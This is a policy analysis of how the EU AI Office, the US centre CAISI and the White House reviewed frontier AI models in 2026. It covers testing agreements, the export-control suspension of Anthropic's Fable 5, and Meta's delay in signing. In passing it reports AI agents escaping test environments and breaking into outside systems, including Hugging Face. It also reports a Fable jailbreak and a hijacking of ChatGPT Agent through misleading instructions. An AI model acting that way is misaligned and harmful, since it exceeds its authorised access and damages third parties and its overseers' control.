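According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office could only ask developers to cooperate until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them. The office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a company to fix problems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

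The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. A law firm's article on Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, gives 29 August, which must be too late because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

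One set of questions, on safety, went to developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stopped people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with the recommendations they received, and how they monitored models after release. A second set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

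Accounts differ on how binding the requests were. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in Europe, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, companies had a legal duty to answer, but the Commission would have to send a second request before it could fine one for not answering. Mondaq mentions no second request and says a provider that ignores a request can face the full fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover. On either account, the Commission had more leverage than CAISI or UK AISI, which cannot fine anyone.

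The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Virkkunen said the safety questions had not gone to every provider because her officials were already in close contact with some. Meta was among five developers that did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request. On 9 October she named OpenAI and Anthropic and said several Chinese firms had also received requests, according to *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung.

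OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code in full. During tests of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said they were already in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before the Commission's new powers began. The companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

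The incidents raised doubts about what the Act covers. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers argued that this exemption might cover an agent that escapes from a test. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. If the lawyers are right, the law is weakest before release, when a review could do most to prevent harm. The code's signatories have promised to manage risks during development too, so the code might cover behaviour that the law does not, though only as a promise.

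On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and whether any had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as required but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that officials were still analysing the answers to the first requests. Virkkunen described formal investigations as a possible next step, so earlier headlines saying that the EU was "investigating" the two companies probably did not refer to formal investigations.

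She also told reporters that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts to test them. On its face, the wording of Article 55 does not go that far. The difference matters most for Meta, which did not sign the code and could argue that good internal testing is enough. Signatories have agreed to outside evaluation whatever the article means. Neither the Commission nor a court had publicly settled the question by December 2026.

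### What a company outside the code faces

Meta and the signatories face the same legal duties and the same maximum fines, but they demonstrate compliance differently. A signatory can show that it follows the code's measures. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company outside the code should explain its own methods, for example by comparing them with the code and accounting for the gaps. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Act allows the Commission to consider adherence to the code when setting a fine, so a company outside the code cannot use adherence to argue for a lower one.

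Signatories also have some influence over how the code works in practice. They have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply it consistently. Meta has no seat there as a signatory, so it could be judged by interpretations that its competitors helped to shape.

By early December 2026, there was little public sign of the promised extra scrutiny. The Commission's requests for information to Chinese firms apparently went to companies that had not signed, since no major Chinese developer was on the September list. But such requests do not imply wrongdoing, and the Commission had also sent them to signatories. No fine, formal investigation or compulsory model evaluation under the Act's general-purpose rules had been publicly reported against Meta or any other company outside the code.

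The Commission has also acted against X and Meta under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Neither case was about whether a developer had let outsiders test its most advanced model. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with Grok. On 2 December it questioned Meta about apps that create fake nude images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

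Under draft rules described by Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the Commission's five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. Staffing may limit the Commission more than time does. In July 2025 the drafters of the safety chapter wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that the existing staff constantly faced urgent deadlines.

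### CAISI's new mandate in 2025

The American government was moving away from regulation in the same months. When Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, he said that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer hold innovators back. Yet national security became the centre of the institute's work. Lutnick told it to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems, in addition to the cyber, biological and chemical risks it already tested for.

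He also gave CAISI the job of guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The institute would therefore ask companies for access to their models while representing their interests against rules like Europe's. This may have made it easier for developers to work with CAISI than with the AI Office, but it also gave CAISI a reason not to seem too demanding.

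President Trump's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, gave CAISI the lead in evaluating the most advanced AI systems for national security risks, "in partnership with" their developers. The institute was to build new tests with security agencies and research bodies, recruit leading researchers, and examine rival countries' systems for back doors and foreign influence. It was also to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party positions. It published its first evaluation of a Chinese developer's models that September.

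The plan did not require any American company to take part. CAISI had a wider mandate to test models than its predecessor, but it still needed agreements with developers to get access to unreleased American models, and it had only the two agreements from August 2024.

Both agreements continued after the change of administration and the American institute's change of name. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their continuing work with the two institutes. OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf. By combining the flaws with misleading instructions that hijacked the agent, the testers could take control of the computer it was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI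 said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

Unlike a score on a biology test, the testers' finding was a specific fault in a product, which the company could repair at once. It suggests that the agreements still had substance after the change of emphasis, although this account comes from OpenAI.

No other major American developer had publicly announced a CAISI agreement by the end of 2025. Their positions in Europe, where the Commission's list dates from September 2026, were quite different:

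| Developer | European code, September 2026 | CAISI agreement, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed in full | Yes |
| Anthropic | Signed in full | Yes |
| Google | Signed in full | No |
| Microsoft | Signed in full | No |
| Amazon | Signed in full | No |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | No |
| Meta | Not signed | No |

Meta was the only one of these seven developers that did not join the European code's safety chapter, and it was still one of five without an agreement in the United States.

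## January to June 2026: five American developers under agreement

CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, more than 20 months after its first two with OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the new urgency in Washington seems to have come from one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and institutions access to the model and warned that its ability to find security weaknesses in software made it too risky to distribute more widely, as Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). A model that finds these weaknesses quickly helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it.

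Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported growing concern in the government about the risks of powerful AI systems, including Mythos. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the May agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The day before CAISI announced the agreements, news outlets reported that the White House was considering executive action that might include clearing new models before release.

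Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that it had worked with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind the June order, which would put the start of the talks around 21 April. The dates fit the view that Mythos changed minds, although Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan had already made CAISI responsible for testing advanced models for national security risks.

### The agreements of 5 May

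Under the new agreements, CAISI does research with the developers and tests their models before and after release. It often tests versions with reduced safeguards, and some of the testing takes place in classified settings. The TRAINS Taskforce provides feedback. NIST also expects the work to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". Officials can use an unreleased model to see how far American developers are ahead of Chinese ones, so CAISI has a reason to want access even to models that pose little danger.

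NIST described CAISI as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. This would presumably have spared companies dealing with each agency separately. But within a month, the June order gave the NSA the central role in a second review scheme.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations before it announced the three new agreements, so those evaluations provide little information about the agreements.

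CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson told Axios that the two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", meaning memoranda of understanding. According to NIST, the changes reflected the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions to CAISI. Both emphasised national security testing and comparisons with foreign systems, so the new memoranda probably did too. As with the 2024 agreements, the public does not know how early testers receive a model, which models the agreements cover, or whether developers must provide versions with reduced safeguards, and this is now true for all five developers. How a developer can end its agreement is also unclear. NIST said the agreements were flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI, so CAISI and the developers may settle some of these points model by model.

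Reuters found on 11 May that the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the agreements. The old link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's website, which did not include details of the testing arrangement, according to TNW's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' questions, and the reason for the removal was unclear.

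The department did take down the announcement, as reported, but it had never published the agreements themselves. The full announcement, dated 5 May, is on NIST's own website, and a NIST email bulletin repeats its opening paragraphs. Reuters' report does not suggest that any of the agreements had ended.

In June, the administration was reported to have told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do, according to unnamed sources cited by Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. If that is right, the government began telling the public less about its tests within weeks of reaching testing agreements with more developers.

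### What the June order says

President Trump was due to sign the order in May, but the White House abruptly postponed the signing after inviting leading AI executives, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Lennett calls the May draft "nearly identical" to the final order, but one of the differences was important to developers, namely how long the government could have a model before its release to trusted partners. The draft allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30.

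The order, as published in the Federal Register, gives instructions to officials and requires nothing of developers. The Treasury Secretary, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, had to lead the design of a voluntary framework within 60 days. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives the deadline as 1 August 2026. Developers could not join the framework until officials had written it.

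Under the framework, a developer would be able to ask the government whether a model it was building counted as a covered frontier model. It could then give officials access to the model, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It could also work with officials to choose which trusted partners would get the model early, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

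The order also sets out how the government would decide which models are covered. Officials first develop tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities, then set a threshold for how capable a covered model must be. The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. According to BGR, the May draft did not give it that role.

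The testing process is classified. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn how its model performed but has no right to know. The order doesn't require the list of covered models to be kept secret or made public, and it gives developers no way to appeal.

This arrangement relies heavily on developers coming forward. The NSA can test a model already on sale, but would normally need the developer's help to test one still in development. A company that did not want its next model designated could choose not to come forward.

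The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public can use it. For Mythos, for example, the period would have ended when Anthropic first shared the model with selected organisations in April. The order does not say that a developer must wait if the government has not finished its review.

### Reports that the review was compulsory

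Under the order, developers do not have to submit anything for review. The review period can be shorter than 30 days, and it ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, not to the public. Some accounts of the order nevertheless made the review sound compulsory. A summary of Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime Of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the process voluntary but also describes it as "requiring developers to submit their systems to federal agencies 30 days before public deployment".

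The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) correctly called the scheme voluntary but said wider release would come "pending the federal review", a condition the order does not contain. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a note by the law firm Taft, is correct about both the scheme's voluntary nature and the end of the 30-day period.

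The administration seemed keen not to appear to be regulating AI. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), repeated that the order authorised no mandatory licensing or clearance. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) cites a social media post in which the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models.

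That reassurance covers only what officials do under section 3 of the order, because section 3(c) says that "nothing in this section" authorises compulsory licensing. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws and says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. A developer therefore could not use the order to stop an agency from restricting a model under a different law. The Commerce Department imposed such a restriction ten days later.

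### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two new versions of Mythos on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards and passed certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Claude Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive work. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

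On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer who was running a script to check whether Fable still worked, lost access at 9:59 pm.

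The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak for Fable. Officials said the jailbreak gave users "Mythos-level capabilities", according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic disagreed, saying on 12 June that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic had seen, the model found a few minor weaknesses that were already known.

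On 30 June Anthropic gave an account slightly less favourable to itself, saying that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness. But it said that every other model it tested on the same tasks could produce the same demonstration, including its less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If attackers could already get this help elsewhere, withdrawing Fable would have done little to stop them.

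That is a strong argument, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders cannot check it. Officials may also have worried that a technique which got past the safeguards on a minor task would later work on a more dangerous one.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. In March, the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use of its models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. This history may have made compromise harder. It does not show that the security concern was a pretext, and the administration also pressed OpenAI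 to limit a release that month.

### A doubtful use of export law

The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which usually restrict what American companies send abroad. They can also apply within the United States, because the law treats giving certain technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country. The department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced model.

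Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule meant to keep American goods and technology away from the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

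The second ground does not fit the letter well, because the rule concerns particular countries and the letter covered foreign nationals of every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but says a worldwide restriction on this basis had no precedent.

A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Fable's users send prompts and receive answers, but never the weights or source code. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

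Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. Giving someone access might then amount to giving them the technology. The essay responds that export rules already treat finished software differently from its source code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the code from the software. By the same reasoning, the possibility of copying a model would not make every answer an export.

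Anthropic did not refuse to comply, but Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, went to court on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its legal authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the case may never settle the question.

The decision also involved fewer agencies than the process in the June order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. Under that order, the NSA's director must consult several other officials to designate a covered model.

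### How the suspension ended

The government first eased the controls on Mythos 5. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use it. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Fable remained unavailable, although it had more safeguards. This makes some sense, because the government could choose who used Mythos 5, whereas Fable would be open to the public.

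Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests to the main model and the model's answers. The company said that in more than 99% of cases the classifier blocked the technique Amazon had reported. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before.

Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the Commerce Department's testers had a high opinion of safeguards that its secretary had considered inadequate for continued public use.

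The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July. The legal restriction had lasted 18 days, although many reports rounded it down to two weeks. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners should receive Mythos 5.

Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The June order says that it creates no approval requirement, but Lutnick's statement does not legally contradict it, because the department had used a different power. Still, developers could reasonably conclude that some models now needed the government's approval to stay on the market.

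Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would supply staff and computing power for the testing and tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. These new commitments are more detailed about the help Anthropic will provide than anything public about its agreement with CAISI, but the company did not give a minimum testing period or say who would decide which models qualified.

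The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Their draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it lets users do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily others could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first point. The government could still have disagreed if there had been a shared scale, but the disagreement would have been more specific.

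### What a testing agreement did not protect

Anthropic had been one of CAISI's first two partners and had let the government test Fable before release. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department restricted the model anyway, acting on new information from Amazon. A testing agreement does not guarantee that officials will accept the results, or that they won't act on new information from someone else.

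The agreement probably did not make Anthropic more vulnerable either. The department based its letter on export law, and it could have sent one to a developer with no testing agreement. Anthropic's relationship with CAISI may even have shortened the suspension, since CAISI's testers already had experience with the company's safeguards.

OpenAI, the other original partner, also had to change a release in June, though without a legal order. At the administration's request, it initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had shared their names with the government, while Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had approved them. Approval would have given officials a say in who could use the model.

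This closely resembled the process in the June order, though officials had not yet written the framework for it. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government access process to become "the long-term default". It called the limited release a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a transparent and fair process.

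## Meta's delay, and why developers sign, wait or refuse

On 23 June 2026, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline, the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was pressing Meta to let officials review its AI models. According to *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, the story relied on four people familiar with the request, which officials had made confidentially by email. It described Meta as the only major American developer that had not agreed to share its models voluntarily.

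Meta did not dispute this. "While we are working through the details, we hope to sign the agreement soon," it told Reuters. Commerce Department spokesman Ben Kass played the matter down, saying that CAISI regularly talks to companies about such agreements, according to Herald Business, a South Korean newspaper.

Both descriptions could be accurate. Approaching developers is part of CAISI's job, but the request became public only 11 days after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The Next Web suggested that the letter made it hard for Meta to see the request as just a courtesy.

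The CAISI agreement that Meta had not signed was separate from the review in the June order. Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* noted that the order's review process did not exist yet and the other five companies had reportedly been sharing models for months. Meta had therefore not joined an arrangement its competitors already used. Calling Meta the "only major developer" without an agreement also left out Amazon, which had no announced agreement with CAISI either.

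In June, Meta had delayed signing CAISI's agreement but had not refused to sign. It had made no public objection to the agreement, whereas a year earlier it had publicly refused the European code and given reasons. In 2024 Meta had argued against British testing on the grounds that an American company should have to comply only with American rules, but that argument does not apply to CAISI, which is an American institute.

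### No public sign of a signature by December

Web and news searches on 4 December 2026 found no report that Meta had signed. That was 164 days after the Times story and Meta's statement about signing "soon". NIST's announcement of 5 May names only Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as new partners.

Meta probably had not signed. NIST announced all five earlier agreements, and Meta would have had good reason to publicise a signature after headlines had called it the last holdout. It could still have signed without the public knowing, because CAISI does not publish its agreements and released less and less information during 2026.

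Meta promised to publish safety reports for its most capable models, covering its risk assessments, its reasons for releasing a model and the weaknesses in its own tests. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 28 April, 20 days after it launched Muse Spark, its new flagship model. Critics of Google had complained about a similar gap in 2025.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published 16 days after the Times story, gives more detail on outside help, including work by five organizations that are not government bodies. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, two non-profits, developed several of the biology tests. Faculty, a British AI company, worked with Meta on another. Irregular, a security testing firm, supplied hacking challenges, and Charlemagne Labs supplied a test of whether the model could persuade people to fall for scams.

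Meta ran many of these tests itself, which makes them less independent than outside tests, but outsiders did some too. Irregular evaluated the first Muse Spark and described its work in *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and the July report also mentions attacks by third parties.

Meta also gave "a small set of external users" access to Muse Spark 1.1 before its launch. The report's governance section does not identify these users, so they could in principle have included officials. It describes the release decision as one Meta made under its own safety framework.

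In one of its biology tests, Meta gave the model programming tools for a task on DNA sequences, following the method that CAISI and UK AISI had used in their 2024 evaluations. Meta could therefore benefit from the institutes' published work without giving either of them a model.

### What Meta released in the meantime

Muse Spark 1.1 was the kind of model government testers would want to see. Meta tested it with and without safeguards and concluded that, without them, the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe involving chemical or biological weapons. Meta could not rule out the same for hacking. It judged that its safeguards reduced both risks to "moderate or lower" and released the model.

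Muse Spark 1.1's hacking results were well below those of the strongest competitors. In a test of reproducing known security flaws in real open-source software, it succeeded with 59.0% of them, compared with 81.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 83.1% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In a harder test that required working attacks, it solved 5 of 869 tasks in two hours, while OpenAI reported 216 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta cautions that the companies ran these tests under different conditions, but the second gap is probably too large for that to explain.

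Meta was much closer to OpenAI in biology. On a test of practical problems in virus laboratories, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 52.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 52.1%, and OpenAI already worked with government testers. Muse Spark 1.1 might have fallen below the June order's threshold, which concerns only hacking, but a CAISI agreement could also cover biological and chemical risks.

In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, according to the Hindustan Times. On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test conducted by an outside firm. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg two days later. Her many questions included whether Meta had told any federal agency, and if so which one and when. She asked for answers by 7 September.

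A testing agreement might have given Meta an obvious office to call. But it might not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had agreements and disclosed similar incidents that summer.

Muse Spark 1.3 followed on 2 September. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, called it "very competitive with frontier models", according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). He said that Meta, unlike other laboratories, had "not yet had to pause" any work over safety. He added that it had spent more on safety and was developing more powerful models. Meta held back the version with the most reasoning time to run more safety tests on it.

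Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers an earlier version that reasons for longer, found that the extra reasoning improved the model's results on biology and chemistry tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses.

Later in September, Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. His account is compatible with Wang's statement, because a company can postpone a release without pausing its other work. The delay also suggests Meta would accept some delay for safety when it controlled the timing.

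### Open weights and secrecy

The dates make it hard to attribute Meta's absence to its history of publishing its models' weights. Quartz pointed out that Muse Spark, the flagship at the time of the Times story, was proprietary. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the model as a turn away from Meta's open-weight strategy. CAISI could have tested it the same way as Claude or ChatGPT. Muse Glimmer came out only in August, weeks after the talks began.

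Plans to release more open-weight models could still have made the talks harder, since Meta cannot recall a model after publishing it. But Meta has not publicly given this as a reason for the delay.

Secrecy is a more plausible reason. In 2024, people at AI companies cited the risk of leaked trade secrets, and The Next Web applied the same reasoning to Meta, which plans to spend well over $100 billion on AI and so has an interest in keeping its newest designs private. The outlet also reported that Meta had suffered a breach that put training secrets at risk, which might have made the company more cautious about giving outsiders access. This is the outlet's inference, and Meta did not say it.

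Government testers do not necessarily need the secrets, though. Britain's institute began by testing models through a chat interface. In July, Meta let outside software developers send requests to Muse Spark 1.1 over the internet and build it into their products without receiving its weights.

The reduced-safeguard version would probably be the most sensitive item. Meta already has a copy of Muse Spark 1.1 that it never trained to refuse requests, which it used to measure the model's capabilities. CAISI would probably want access to something similar. Anyone who broke into that copy could ask for help that the public version refuses, so Meta would have good reason to negotiate carefully over where it is kept and who may use it. But its five competitors signed despite facing the same risk, so secrecy might explain a few months of negotiations better than it would explain Meta never signing.

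### Legal risk and the fear of a licence

Lawyers could see a legal risk in joining CAISI's scheme, though no developer has publicly given that as its reason for staying out. If CAISI warned a company about a dangerous weakness and the company released the model anyway, victims could use the warning as evidence that the company knew. Companies have some reason to worry about their internal documents. In August, 15 Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach and said that the company might have violated consumer protection laws, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026).

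However, Meta already produces evidence of this kind. In its July report, it publicly acknowledges what the unprotected model could contribute to. A CAISI finding would add to that record, but avoiding the tests would also be a legal risk, because a court might ask why Meta had turned down free expert help that its competitors accepted. The legal argument seems too evenly balanced to explain much on its own.

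Developers have more reason to fear that a voluntary review will turn into a licence. OpenAI's objection in June to making limited releases the norm reflects a similar concern. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of a CNBC story, reports that the mechanism under the June order could give the White House a decisive say in which companies got early access to the most advanced models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the partners in their own early-access programmes.

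A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve or reject model releases, and that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models. David Sacks, an investor who used to lead the White House's AI policy, was worried that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, had come close to the leading American models in independent tests. He warned that too much bureaucracy could make the United States lose its lead in AI.

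Meta has not said it shares this fear, and staying out would give it only limited protection. The Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, and it could try the same against a developer that had never signed anything. The House bill of November 2026 would make review compulsory whether or not a developer had volunteered. If a developer as prominent as Meta stayed out, the bill's supporters could cite that as proof that voluntary review does not work.

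### Unwritten rules and an unstable agency

In June, Meta could reasonably have said that it did not know what it would be agreeing to. The Next Web noted that nobody outside the government knew what evaluators would test under the new order, how long they would keep a model or what they could do with their findings. Tom's Hardware had reported in May that it was unclear how the CAISI agreements would fit with the White House review officials were then considering. A cautious company might have wanted to see both sets of rules before signing up.

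That reason became weaker in August. On 3 August a White House official said that the administration had finished the details of its voluntary hacking tests, and Meta was among the companies it invited to discuss them the next day. The public still did not know several details, including how officials would report the results. But if Meta had mainly been waiting for rules, it would probably have signed in the autumn, and there is no evidence that it did.

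CAISI's instability is another possible concern. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as its director after four days. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the post, but White House officials worried about his ties to the company, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. Chris Fall replaced him, but by November the centre had no permanent director. It also lacked a permanent legal basis and had already renegotiated its first two agreements.

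A company handing over an unreleased model would want to know who will be responsible for it in a year, and whether the agency will still follow the same policy. The administration did not always follow one policy even within the same month. In May, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described one group of officials removing Anthropic's models from government use while another tried to give agencies more access to them.

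No developer has publicly raised this objection, though it would be a sensible one, and the companies' behaviour suggests they don't share it. Google, Microsoft and xAI all signed within weeks of Burns's departure. OpenAI, which had worked with the centre since 2024, said in August that it wanted Commerce's own AI experts to have the central role in the government's hacking tests, according to Khaleej Times. OpenAI, at least, seems to have trusted those experts more than the likely alternatives.

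### What a developer gains by signing

Microsoft has explained its decision more fully than most developers. In a company statement quoted by Fox Business, Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that testing shows whether systems work as intended and helps the company stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks. She also called rigorous testing essential to building "trust and confidence" in advanced AI. There is some independent support for her claim that testing shows whether systems work as intended, though all these reasons are typical of a press release.

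The benefits of expert testing are the easiest to document. CAISI's testers had already found two serious flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI did not know about. Meta's July report suggests that government testers might find flaws in Meta's model too. With all the model's safeguards on, an automated attacker still obtained prohibited answers to 3.9% of 254 requests for help with severe cyberattacks. A better attacker would probably succeed more often, since Meta acknowledged that its attacks had limitations and that skilled attempts to get around a model's refusals "remain an open problem".

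Private firms can do some of this work, and Meta already pays for expert advice on biological weapons. The government's main advantage is its classified knowledge about weapons, so CAISI would help a developer with good private testers more on weapons risks than on ordinary software flaws.

Signing may also give a developer influence over the tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House in late July to discuss the planned hacking tests. A company that works with CAISI's researchers every week can point out a badly designed test before officials rely on its results. Yet Meta received an invitation to the August meeting without having signed an agreement, so a large developer does not have to sign to be heard. Signing probably gives a developer more influence over the technical details, which researchers working on a model are more likely to settle than executives at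 a White House meeting.

No public evidence shows that any of the five companies signed to win government contracts, though that would be an obvious commercial motive. The Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 despite the company's review agreement. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also outlined a six-month plan to phase out government use of Anthropic's products. Companies may hope that cooperating with one department will please others, but that is only a guess.

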